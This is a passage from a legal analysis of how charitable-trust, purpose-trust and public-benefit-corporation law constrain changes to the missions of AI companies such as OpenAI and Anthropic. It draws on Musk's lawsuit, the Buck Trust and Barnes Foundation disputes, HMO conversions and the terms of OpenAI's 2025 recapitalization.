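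A stockholder who meets the threshold still faces section 365's safe harbor, and the directors usually would not have to pay damages. The best realistic result is an order that blocks the decision or makes the board reconsider it. A stockholder who thinks the board has sacrificed too much profit for the public can also bring the same kind of suit, and investors probably have that complaint more often.

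The OpenAI Foundation's stake is far above the threshold. Anthropic's trust has a single share with no claim on profits, so it would probably fail both tests. Both bodies can replace directors, so neither has much need to sue, but a lawsuit could help in a dispute over a decision the directors had already carried out.

### Enforcers of a purpose trust

The enforcer of a noncharitable purpose trust can sue the trustees for breaking its terms, but cannot use that claim against the directors of a company the trust owns. If the directors of a trust-owned mill closed its night shift, the enforcer would have to show that the trustees had breached their own duty, for example by re-electing those directors without asking about the closure.

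Choosing who can enforce the trust matters as much as choosing the trustees. The mill's founder might name the millworkers' union, which would notice a layoff at once but might care less about the price of flour. If she named the investors, she would give the right to enforce the trust to the people it restrains, and they would mostly sue when the trustees had cost them money. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company itself and to sufficiently large groups of long-term stockholders.

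Trustees may also be able to sue each other. Traynor called it settled law that a trustee of a private trust can sue to stop a fellow trustee from violating the trust's terms. He reasoned that trustees of a charity had an even stronger claim to this right, because a charity's beneficiaries can rarely protect themselves. That reasoning applies equally to a trust with no beneficiaries, though a Delaware court would be free to decide otherwise.

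### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, in the most expensive test so far of whether a private person can hold an AI company to its founding purpose. He had contributed $38 million through an intermediary. In early 2018 he proposed taking charge of the organization, either by owning most of a for-profit arm or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but his co-founders refused, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He left the board that year and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

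Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, chiefly for breach of contract. He argued that OpenAI's founders had agreed to develop AGI as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. He withdrew that case in June and filed a wider one in federal court in August, where he also claimed that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust. A plaintiff in a contract case enforces a promise made to him, but the purpose of a charitable trust belongs to the public, so a plaintiff needs some reason why he should be the one to enforce it.

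Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025 that Musk had not shown this, but she offered him an early trial on his central claims.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing because his money had passed through intermediaries. In January 2026 the judge rejected this and let the case go to trial, reasoning that otherwise many charitable gifts would have no one to enforce them. Her ruling was more favorable to donors than *Herzog*, in which the Connecticut court cited a 1979 California decision that a charity's duty to use gifts properly does not entitle donors to sue. OpenAI's lawyers also argued at trial that the donations came without conditions (The Decoder, 2026).

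By the time of the three-week trial in Oakland, the remaining claims over the founding purpose were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else) and, against Microsoft, helping OpenAI commit the breach. Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring and dismiss Altman and Brockman. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion in gains, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

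On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss "on the spot".

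Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Counting back from August 2024, his trust claim was late if the harm occurred before August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was late if it occurred before August 2022. The cutoff for Microsoft, which he added to the case in November 2024, was November 2021. Musk testified that he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that a co-founder so close to the company's early workings should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

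The jurors found that Musk's claims were filed too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, explains that under the verdict form, jurors who reached that finding were to skip the questions of whether Musk's donations had created a trust and whether Microsoft had helped to break one. Fortune (2026) also reported that the verdict left the merits undecided.

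Musk called this a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Time limits are useful because memories fade and people make plans assuming that old decisions will stand. Microsoft, for example, invested billions of dollars in OpenAI while Musk waited. But time limits work poorly when an organization moves away from its founding purpose gradually. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, changed its certificate in 2020, later took Microsoft's largest investments and restructured in 2025. A donor who sues at the beginning can show little harm, but the time limit may have passed by the time the harm is obvious.

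Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party can ordinarily appeal only when the whole case is over, and his competition-law claims are still pending. On May 19 his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed so he could appeal without waiting. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

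### Rivals, insiders and public enforcers

The argument for letting more people sue begins with the size of charities' assets. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in a company valued at $500 billion is worth about $130 billion, nearly a quarter of what Americans gave to all charities in 2023. A few hundred officials, who work mostly on small charities and dishonest fundraisers, cannot closely watch assets on that scale. Officials also make mistakes. In *Holt* the attorney general asked the wrong question, and in *Smithers* the attorney general settled for less than the donor's family thought the hospital owed.

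Musk lost, but his case gave the public sworn testimony from OpenAI's former directors and executives, which describes Altman's conduct in far more detail than anything the company had published. An attorney general who negotiates a settlement in private may learn just as much without the public learning it.

His case also best illustrates the danger. OpenAI's lead lawyer called it "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A competitor can have a sound claim, and Musk's motives do not show whether OpenAI kept its promises. They matter more in judging the remedies he sought. Removing Altman and undoing the restructuring would have hurt a rival of xAI whether or not it helped the public. A charity that spends two years defending itself, even successfully, also uses money and attention it could have put toward its purpose.

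A private plaintiff can also give up the public's claim in exchange for something else. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute, including the competition claims, OpenAI's claims against Musk, and anything else without a final judgment. The talks are confidential. In a settlement, Musk could drop his appeal over the charitable trust in return for a concession that benefits only xAI.

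Letting anyone sue is even more of a problem when the purpose is vague. If any member of the public could go to court over whether OpenAI benefits humanity, one plaintiff could argue that it released a model too early and another that it released the same model too late, both on plausible readings of the mission. Directors would face a lawsuit whatever they did, and the plaintiffs with the most money would have the most influence over what the purpose meant.

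Most of these objections apply to rivals and strangers, and have little force against the people Traynor let into court. The three college trustees would not have gained business from the college's defeat, and they knew what its board was doing. Requiring the attorney general to be included also addresses the problem of private bargains, because someone in the case then represents the public. A reasonable rule would therefore let insiders sue freely, let donors sue if their gifts carried definite conditions, and require the attorney general's involvement or a judge's approval before any private plaintiff settled.

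Current law comes fairly close to that rule for a California charity, but much less close for a PBC or a purpose trust. Two public officials can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's duties and have shown that they will step in when the stakes are large and visible. At Anthropic, those with a clear right to sue are mainly the company and its investors. Some of them may care a great deal about the mission, but the fourth premise requires an enforcer who will act when the mission costs the investors money.

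## How the purpose or the terms can lawfully be changed

An enforcer can hold trustees and directors only to the terms in force at the time. The argument's fifth premise is that trustees and directors cannot rewrite the terms that restrain them. American law allows several kinds of change, which differ mainly in who has to agree.

### Changes that need no court

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a corporation may "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes. In an ordinary company, the directors propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. A nonprofit nonstock corporation has no stockholders, so a majority of its directors can amend the certificate alone unless the certificate gives someone else a vote. If the flour mill's founder had given her voting share to a charity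 with seven directors, four of them could replace "the town" with "the region".

A founder can make this harder by writing a higher threshold into the certificate, such as six of seven directors, which the board cannot repeal by a smaller vote. She can also require the consent of members who do not sit on the board. Otherwise the main protection is the rule Traynor applied to the osteopathic college, under which an amendment may govern how the charity uses later gifts but does not free the money it already holds.

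The Delaware Code also does not authorize a charitable nonstock corporation to merge into a stock corporation if the merger would end or impair the charity's charitable status. A separate provision bars any nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a public benefit corporation (PBC).

The terms of a trust can include a power to amend them. The settlor may keep that power or give it to the trustees or an outsider, and whoever holds it can change the terms without asking a judge. Community foundations, which manage many donors' gifts for one region, usually have a "variance power" that lets them redirect a gift when its original terms no longer suit the region. Courts can still rule that a foundation has misused this power. In 1999 a New York court ruled that one of the country's largest community foundations had overstepped its authority 28 years earlier by redirecting money earmarked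 for a specific charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Says New York Community Trust Was Wrong to Redirect Earmarked Money* (1999).

The most important choice is who holds the power to change the terms. If the mill's founder keeps it, she can correct her mistakes while she is alive. If she gives it to the investors, they can release themselves from the terms. The terms Anthropic described in 2023 similarly let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its trust.

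### Giving up public benefit status

A company can also stop being a PBC, which leaves the owners in place but removes the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Until 2020, Delaware required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock for this change. The legislature then cut the threshold to a simple majority for both becoming and ceasing to be a PBC, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*.

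The difference is larger than it looks because the law counts all outstanding voting stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 70% of a company's voting stock take part, giving up PBC status now requires about 71% of the votes cast, down from about 95% under the old rule. A lower threshold also makes the status easier to adopt, and founders may be more willing to try a company form they can leave. But an investor with 34% of the votes can no longer single-handedly block a company from giving up the status.

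The stockholders cannot start the process, because the directors must first propose the amendment and declare it advisable. A trust or nonprofit that elects most of the board can therefore prevent the change as long as it keeps that power and its directors stay loyal. Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on amendments that would harm its special rights, but the trust or nonprofit probably could not rely on that vote, because dropping the public benefit changes the company's purpose without changing the rights of the special share. A careful founder can again write a higher threshold into the certificate.

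### Deviation and cy pres

When nobody has the power to amend a trust, its trustees can ask a court to change the terms. Under equitable deviation, a court may change the administrative terms, which govern how the trustees pursue the purpose, if the settlor did not know of or foresee the present circumstances. If the mill's deed required the trustees to keep their money at the town's bank and the bank closed, a court could let them use another bank, but they would still have to serve the town.

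Changing the purpose itself requires cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". An older Roman case applied the same idea. A man had left money to a city for yearly games in his memory, but such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus advised against returning the money to the heirs and told the city's leading citizens to find a lawful way to commemorate the man. *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) recounts the case and traces the doctrine through English law. Early American judges mostly rejected the doctrine, partly because they distrusted English law and partly because one version had let the Crown redirect gifts regardless of the donor's wishes.

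Under the traditional American test, carrying out the purpose must have become impossible, impracticable or illegal. The settlor must also have had a general charitable intent, meaning that the settlor would have preferred a similar charitable use to taking the property back. If a court finds no such intent, the property returns to the settlor or the settlor's estate. In Macon, Georgia, a donor had left land for a whites-only park. The Georgia courts held that the restriction could not stand and that the donor had no broader charitable intent, so the land went to his heirs instead of remaining a public park.

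Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* describes how the rules for changing a charitable purpose have loosened. Under the American Law Institute's 2003 restatement of trust law, a summary that courts often follow, a court can change a purpose that has become "wasteful", and it presumes the donor had a general charitable intent unless someone disproves it. The new purpose need only reasonably approximate the old one. Delaware also has a statute that applies cy pres, the doctrine that lets courts make such changes, to noncharitable purpose trusts.

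Ryan coded more than 1,300 American cases from 1820 to 2019 to measure how courts have used cy pres. With each decade, courts became 1.4% more likely to apply it, which compounds to about a third over two centuries. The terms of the trust made far more difference. When the settlor had named someone to receive the property if the gift failed, a court was 82.6% less likely to change the purpose. Courts were 75.5% more likely to change the purpose for educational trusts and more than twice as likely for medical ones, perhaps because diseases disappear and hospitals merge. The data include only cases with published opinions, so they omit quiet settlements and requests that trustees never made. Still, they suggest that naming a fallback recipient can greatly reduce the chance that a court later changes the purpose.

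The line between purpose and administration is not always clear. Gary cites the legal scholar Alex Johnson's complaint that judges can decide a case by labeling a term as one or the other, since deviation is much easier to obtain than cy pres. Two well-known disputes over place show how much the label can matter.

### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow of Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. Her will left the rest of her estate, after other gifts, in trust for "providing care for the needy in Marin County, California" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes in the county. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) recounts that the estate included 69,156 shares of Belridge Oil, which the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $253 million.

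Buck had named the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation serving five counties, to distribute the income. Each year the foundation was giving far more to Marin, the wealthiest county in its region, than to the other four together, and groups outside Marin pressed it to share the money, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*. The foundation could use its variance power only if its distribution committee voted unanimously. In January 1984 four members voted to loosen the restriction, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation asked a court to apply cy pres.

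The foundation argued that the trust's growth, Marin's wealth and the greater needs of neighboring counties made the restriction "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, or that it had met all of Marin's needs. John Simon of Yale University supported the foundation, arguing that Buck had made an ordinary local gift that became enormous through a "posthumous surprise", and that she might have wished to share her unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbors.

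The foundation's own records weakened its case. A year before the petition, its director, Martin Paley, had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would do so for at least five years. To show that spending in Marin was inefficient, the foundation had to call its own staff to criticize grants it had praised, and the charities that had received those grants turned against it. Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence about needs in the other counties.

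In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and asked to resign. A group of 46 objectors from outside Marin kept pressing for the change, so Thompson still had to rule. On August 15 he held that cy pres did not apply, finding that Buck had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". A new Marin Community Foundation took over the trust, by then worth more than $400 million. The trust paid over $12 million in lawyers' fees.

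Dale points out that the case changed no law, though commentators often call it a landmark in the law of cy pres. Existing precedents were already too narrow for the foundation's argument, and since nobody appealed, no higher court considered widening them. The later addition of "wasteful" would probably not help a foundation in the same position, because Gary's example of waste is an endowment that produces far more income than its program needs, and on Paley's evidence Marin could have used every dollar. The ruling therefore supports a fairly strict principle that trustees may not move money from a purpose they can still carry out merely because they have found a better one.

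### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, hung his collection of Impressionist and modern paintings in a gallery he built in 1925 in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. The agreement that governed his foundation required the collection to stay there, in the arrangement he had chosen, and limited the board to five trustees. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money, and it asked a Pennsylvania court for permission to expand its board to 15 and move the collection to central Philadelphia. Three local foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the collection moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

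The foundation argued that a modern nonprofit needed a larger board and that it could not survive without the three foundations' support, which depended on the move (Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation*). In January 2004, before accepting the financial argument, Judge Stanley Ott told the board to find out how much it could raise by selling a country property and art that was not on display, and to study whether a gallery in Philadelphia would cover its costs. Museums generally consider it unethical to sell art to cover running costs, but Ott wrote that these ethical problems "may have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes", as Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* reported.

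That December he approved the move. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), he found that the sales would bring in about $20 million, too little to keep the foundation solvent, and that relocating was "the least drastic modification" of Barnes's plan that would work. Art students who opposed the move had argued that selling one valuable Courbet and raising admission prices would eliminate the deficit. They had taken part only as friends of the court, and their lawyers were unsure whether they had standing to appeal.

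Ott treated the gallery's location as an administrative term that he could change to save the foundation's educational purpose. He had quoted that purpose from the original charter on the first page of his January opinion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle*. In the Buck case, location was part of the purpose because it determined where the charity would do its work. The distinction is defensible, since a student can learn from the same painting in either building. But Barnes had specified the setting in great detail, and the gallery in Merion may have been much of what he wanted to give.

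The donors also partly created the financial necessity by choosing to make their money conditional on the move. If the three foundations had offered to raise the same $150 million for a gallery in Merion, the court would have had no reason to approve the move. Their condition did as much as the Barnes Foundation's deficit to determine which of Barnes's terms had to change. An investor could put similar pressure on a company's founding purpose by refusing to lend unless the terms change, and a judge who asks only whether the organization can afford its terms may approve the change in good faith.

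Ott declined to reopen the decision in 2011 (Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011)), and the collection moved the next year into a new building with a replica of the original interior. In 2023 a judge allowed the foundation to lend some paintings and temporarily display them outside Barnes's arrangement. ArtsJournal (2023) called this "another stumbling step" away from the donor's wishes. Lending a few paintings is a smaller change for a museum that has already moved than it would have been in Merion. Modest changes can add up to a large departure from the founder's terms, even when each is reasonable compared with the one before.

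### Selling the business and keeping the money charitable

A nonprofit can sell its business, or turn it into a for-profit company, as long as the charity receives fair value. The buyer is not bound by the founding purpose, but the proceeds continue to serve that purpose or a similar one. Nonprofit health plans in California became for-profit companies under this rule. State law required a converting health maintenance organization (HMO), which provides care to members for a fixed fee, to give its "fair market value" to charity, and the state's Department of Corporations had to approve the deal.

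The early payments were low. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan* compared what three HMOs paid with what they were worth after converting.

| Plan and year of conversion | Paid to charity | Later value | Payment as a share of later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHP, 1985 | $38.6 million | $150 million on the stock market, 1986 | 26% |
| Inland Health, 1985 | $562,000 | $37.5 million when sold, 1986 | 1.5% |
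| HEALS, 1987 | $2.1 million | $7.5 million when sold | 28% |

Some of each increase may have come from new capital and better management after the conversion, and the charity had no claim to that part. Those changes can hardly explain the increase at Inland Health, whose price rose about 67-fold in little more than a year.

The managers of Health Net, a larger HMO, tried to buy it in the early 1990s for $108 million. They would have paid $1.5 million themselves, and Health Net would have paid the rest from its earnings over 15 years. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, objected that the price was far too low, and the hospital company Humana then bid $225 million (Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*). The state could then compare the managers' offer with a competing bid. Health Net's conversion created the California Wellness Foundation.

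The largest case was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold 19.6% of the shares to the public for $517 million. At that price the 80.4% it kept was worth about $2.1 billion. The state at first approved the restructuring without requiring a payment to charity. In 1994 the Department of Corporations decided that this had failed to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets, and Blue Cross proposed to give a foundation $100 million, according to Consumer Reports (2013). That was less than 5% of the value of its remaining shares.

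The state refused. In spring 1994 it was asking for at least $100 million in donations that year and at least 40% of Blue Cross's WellPoint stock (Los Angeles Times (1994)), which would have been worth some $850 million at the 1993 price. By September 1995 it had obtained a commitment of $3.2 billion, 32 times the original proposal. The merger planned alongside this settlement then collapsed, putting the charities in doubt for a time, but Blue Cross eventually handed over all its assets to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Under the 1995 plan, one foundation would make grants and the other would gradually sell the stock and pass on 80% of the proceeds (Los Angeles Times (1995)). The state could reject six nominees to the foundations' boards.

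The public offering had valued the nonprofit's stake at about $2.1 billion, so most of the value existed before the negotiations began. WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, later told Governing that the charities had benefited from the company's good performance, which explains part of the gain, since the stock had risen after 1993.

Other states got much less. The American Prospect reported that a 1995 Georgia law made it easier for the state's Blue Cross plan to convert and to argue that it owed the public nothing. Nevada regulators, including an insurance commissioner who had once worked for Blue Cross, failed to value the local plan before a Colorado plan took it over in 1996, and the state ended up with $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

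Even the California settlement saved the money rather than the way the business was run. Blue Cross had been a nonprofit insurer, and its successors make grants to improve health. That is a reasonable substitute if the founders cared mainly about health, but the mill's founder wanted a working mill, and a rich foundation would not replace it. The same problem arises when a nonprofit's purpose concerns how a company develops a technology. In 2025, former OpenAI employees and other petitioners asked two attorneys general to block a restructuring that they feared would free the company from its public mission (Fortune (2025)). No payment to the nonprofit would have made up for the loss of that mission.

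### The argument against binding later generations

Philanthropists and lawyers have long worried about the "dead hand", the control that donors keep over property after they die. The case against such control, and so against the fifth premise, has four parts:

1. Founders cannot foresee the conditions in which their terms will apply.
2. People who live in those conditions can better judge what will do good.
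3. The dead have no interests that a change could harm.
4. The property is partly the public's, because charities receive tax relief.

If these claims are true, it seems to follow that later generations should be free to change a founder's terms when they think a change would do more good.

Donors have sometimes failed to foresee how conditions would change. They endowed research on polio and hospitals for tuberculosis, and medicine largely removed the need for both. A Massachusetts donor left money to help end slavery, which the United States then abolished. But cy pres already covers such cases, and judges redirected the money to related needs. Donors also foresee more than their critics assume. Buck's lawyer recalled that she thought her oil shares were worth much more than their market price and told him not to sell them. Some conditions that founders provide for are easy to predict,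 such as investors wanting a larger return.

Later people usually know more than the founder did, but they may also have motives that the founder wanted to guard against. The mill's trustees know the price of flour better than the founder could have, but that is no reason to trust their judgment when a rival offers them well-paid posts. Later people can also disagree with each other, as the San Francisco Foundation and the charities of Marin did in 1986, so releasing property from the founder's terms means giving a particular person or group the power to decide.

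Even if the dead have no interests, living people rely on their terms. Marin's charities had hired staff and planned programs on the strength of Buck's will, and people considering a gift want to know whether their conditions will be respected. *Motive, Duty, and the Management of Restricted Charitable Gifts* (Eason, 2010) quotes Rob Atkinson's description of a bargain in which society allows lasting control and receives wealth "devoted to recognizably 'public' purposes". The bargain depends on the claim that donors would otherwise give less. Dale knew of no data on this and suggested checking whether donations fell in Britain after a 1960 law widened cy pres there. Fundraisers, at least, seem to believe that donors care. Soon after the Buck ruling, a national group of community foundations advertised that a gift would live on, "always carrying out the purpose you originally established",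 without mentioning the foundations' variance powers.

The public's stake is the hardest point to answer. Gary argues that the public should have a voice separate from the donor's and the charity's, through the attorney general and the courts. Cases about race support her. A Maryland court removed a whites-only restriction from a gift to a nursing home and let the home keep the money, even though the donor had named another charity to receive it if the first gift failed. Few people would now defend the donor's terms. These cases are a reason to give the public a say, but they would not justify letting the charity's managers or a company's investors change the terms. Gary's argument also applies less well to a PBC or a noncharitable purpose trust, since neither receives a charity's tax relief. There the public's claim would have to rest on the harm the company could do to the public.

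The argument therefore succeeds against terms that nobody can ever alter, which the law rarely enforces anyway. It does not show who should have the power to alter them. It is also weaker for the AI companies than for Barnes or Buck, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their terms within the last eleven years and many of the people who wrote them are still there. Changing the terms would often release living people from limits they accepted themselves.

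### Who has to approve

| Route | What it can change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Amending a nonprofit's certificate | The stated purpose, though not the duties attached to existing gifts | Its own directors, unless the certificate adds someone |
| Using a power reserved in a trust | Whatever the power covers | Whoever the terms name |
| Deviation | Administrative terms | A court |
| Cy pres | The purpose | A court |
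| Giving up PBC status | The duty to balance profit against public benefit | The board, then a majority of the voting stock |
| Selling or converting a nonprofit's business | Who controls the business, with its value remaining charitable | The nonprofit's board and, in many cases, a regulator or judge |

Requiring an outsider's approval forces the people who want a change to justify it to someone who does not gain from it. Ott made the Barnes trustees investigate alternatives they had little reason to look for. Thompson's court allowed critics of the San Francisco Foundation to test the foundation's claims against its own memos. In the Blue Cross case, the regulator's refusal was worth about $3.1 billion to charity. When four directors amend a certificate or investors use an escape clause, nobody is required to hear objections.

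Outsiders also make mistakes. The same California department that obtained $3.2 billion had first let Blue Cross restructure without paying anything. Legislatures may want the money for themselves or their constituents. In the mid-1990s the California State Assembly passed a bill to move the assets of all the new health foundations into one large public foundation, though it died in the State Senate, according to Yates and David of the California Wellness Foundation. Going to court is also slow and expensive, with $12 million in legal fees in the Marin case. Small trusts can sometimes avoid this. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted, trustees can wind up a charitable trust worth less than $50,000 after notifying the attorney general, without a court's permission.

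Approval by insiders can be enough if they gain nothing from the change and the threshold is high. The San Francisco Foundation's unanimity rule let three of seven members block a change the other four wanted. The danger is greatest when the people who must approve a change also profit from it. A power held by investors carries this danger whatever majority it requires, because a higher threshold only requires agreement from more people who stand to profit.

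Anthropic has a point that a new structure may need a way out, but that does not explain why stockholders should control the way out. The mill's founder could have let her investors ask a judge to release them if the arrangement failed, instead of letting them release themselves. Charity law provides something like this by default for gifts already made, so the fifth premise is fairly secure for those gifts. For PBCs and trusts with reserved powers, the premise holds only if the founders wrote the protection into the documents.

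## The OpenAI Foundation since the 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change course, and in October 2025 it completed a different plan that kept the nonprofit in control. The conditions the attorneys general obtained are now the main obstacle to another attempt to end that control.

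### From capped profits to ordinary stock

When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it limited investors' earnings to a fixed multiple of their investment. Any profit beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, with its earnings capped at 100 times that amount, or $100 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

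Later investors pressed OpenAI to change its structure. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company converted to a structure with ordinary, uncapped shares. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, then led a $40 billion investment, which it could reduce if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of 2025. The three foundations had applied the same kind of pressure to the Barnes Foundation when they offered to help only if its paintings moved to Philadelphia.

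Under the December 2024 plan, the for-profit would have become a PBC in which the nonprofit owned shares but had no control. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) reported that more than 50 organizations petitioned against the plan in April 2025. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the two groups leading them, had tried to loosen the terms of the Buck Trust in the 1980s. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it.

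Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing OpenAI's plans since October 9, 2024. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the offices of the Delaware and California attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise attributes the reversal to prompting by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

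OpenAI still dropped the profit caps. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers. Competition does make it less likely that a company will earn enough for a cap to matter. But if the caps were unlikely to matter, investors had little reason to insist on removing them. Some may only have wanted simpler terms, but the threat to turn $6.6 billion into debt suggests that others thought the caps could cost them a great deal.

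OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025 that it had completed the recapitalization. The Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, with all of their shares now rising in value together.

Critics argued that the nonprofit's 26% stake was too small. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, because it was giving up its claim on the outcome in which AGI goes well and the company is worth trillions. As a simplified example, if the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit had owned everything beyond that, its share of a $4 trillion company would have been $3 trillion, compared with about $1 trillion from a 26% stake.

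| Company's eventual value | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these invented figures, the exchange helps the nonprofit if the company is moderately successful and hurts it if the company is extraordinarily successful, which is the case the caps were meant for. The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The table leaves out this extra equity because OpenAI calls it "significant" without giving an amount.

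The board approved the terms unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers. OpenAI could also argue that a larger share of a company that couldn't raise money might have been worth less to the nonprofit. That is a reasonable defense of removing the caps, but it does not explain why the nonprofit should have received 26% in return rather than, say, 40%.

### What the attorneys general obtained

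OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office is dated October 27, 2025. Delaware published a similar list of conditions the next day. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the California memorandum, and no clause gives anyone other than the two parties a right to enforce it. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so a future attorney general and the Foundation's board could end it without a hearing at which others could object.

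| Condition | How long it lasts | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's board and can veto certain changes | While the Foundation holds its Class N shares | The Foundation's board gives up the shares |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | No end date | The company amends its certificate, probably in breach of the memorandum |
| A Foundation committee can halt a release | No end date | The Foundation's board narrows the committee's powers after notifying the attorney general |
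| The company gives the Foundation staff and technology free of charge | No end date | The Foundation agrees in writing |
| California gets 21 days' notice of major changes | As long as the memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing |

The memorandum does not mention a public share offering, and none of these conditions would lapse because of one.

The Foundation's Class N shares give it the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. The memorandum also gives it the power to remove them, but without the word "sole". Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, from the coalition behind the 2025 open letter, interprets this to mean that the Foundation shares the removal power with others. If so, someone else could remove a director, but only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

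The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or change its certificate in ways that specifically harm the Class N holder. It needs approval to issue any new shares that carry a vote on directors, except for some Class B stock.

These rights do not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI sold the public new shares equal to a quarter of those already outstanding, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 20.8%, but it would still appoint every director. The greater risk is that, before an offering, investors who dislike the Class N shares could make their money conditional on weakening them, as earlier investors did with the profit caps. The Foundation's board would decide whether to agree.

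The company's certificate must contain the rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions, but the memorandum does not define a safety matter. Suppose managers propose to spend less on monitoring a model during training, which would also speed up the work. The board can weigh the savings against everything else if it treats this as an ordinary budget decision, but must ignore them if it treats it as a safety decision. In practice, the directors will usually decide which kind of decision it is.

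The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and must receive the information the directors receive.

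The committee is therefore well protected against the company's managers but less so against the Foundation's own board, which can change the committee's authority after giving California advance notice.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the change at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that omits material facts does not count. He has no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a change he opposed. Twenty-one days is very little time to prepare a case, given that Delaware's review of the recapitalization took 384 days, though he would start with what his office learned in its own review.

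The company's mission must match the Foundation's, and the Foundation's mission must remain in place "as of the Recapitalization", but the memorandum does not require notice if the Foundation later amends its own certificate. Delaware will receive notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not include a new purpose. Charity law would still restrict what the Foundation could do with assets it already holds.

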